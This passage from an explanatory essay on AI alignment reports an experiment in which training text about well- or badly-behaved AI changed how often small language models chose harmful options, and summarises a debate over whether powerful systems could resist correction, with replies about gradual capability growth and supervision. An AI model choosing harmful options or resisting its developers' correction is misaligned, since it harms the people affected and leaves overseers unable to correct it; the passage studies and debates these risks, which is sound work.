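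An experiment by Cameron Tice and colleagues, published in January 2026, is more encouraging. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. They then recorded how often the models chose a harmful option in written scenarios. Harmful choices became more common with extra text about badly behaved AI, and fell from 45 to 9 per cent with extra text about well-behaved AI. Later training weakened the differences but didn't remove them.

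Here the training changed the models in the obvious direction, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that preferences are practically impossible to predict. But the models were small by current standards, and choosing an option in a written scenario is weaker evidence of a model's preferences than how it acts over days with real tools. The remaining 9 per cent would also be far too many for a system with access to anything dangerous.

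Both experiments support the weak conclusion, but neither establishes the strong one. They also explain when training goes wrong more usefully than evolution can. A developer can respond to the Anthropic experiment by changing the instructions in her training tasks, whereas the invention of condoms gives her only a general reason to be careful.

Yudkowsky and Soares are not satisfied by such experiments, because researchers can run them only on systems too weak to resist correction, and the danger comes from systems strong enough to resist successfully. Whatever developers learn from the weak systems has to work the first time they rely on it with a strong one. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between weak and strong systems. Nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, for example, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar range.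 Christiano likewise sees no reason why developers would have to train a system at a low level of intelligence and then trust it at a much higher one, when they could keep training it as its abilities grow.

How reassuring this is depends on how closely people can supervise AI systems as they improve. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. If people can check what a system is doing and retrain it when it goes wrong, its situation is like that of a dog with a careful breeder or a child with attentive parents. If it acts and learns for long periods and no one can judge the results, its developers will have less chance to correct it, even though they chose its objective.
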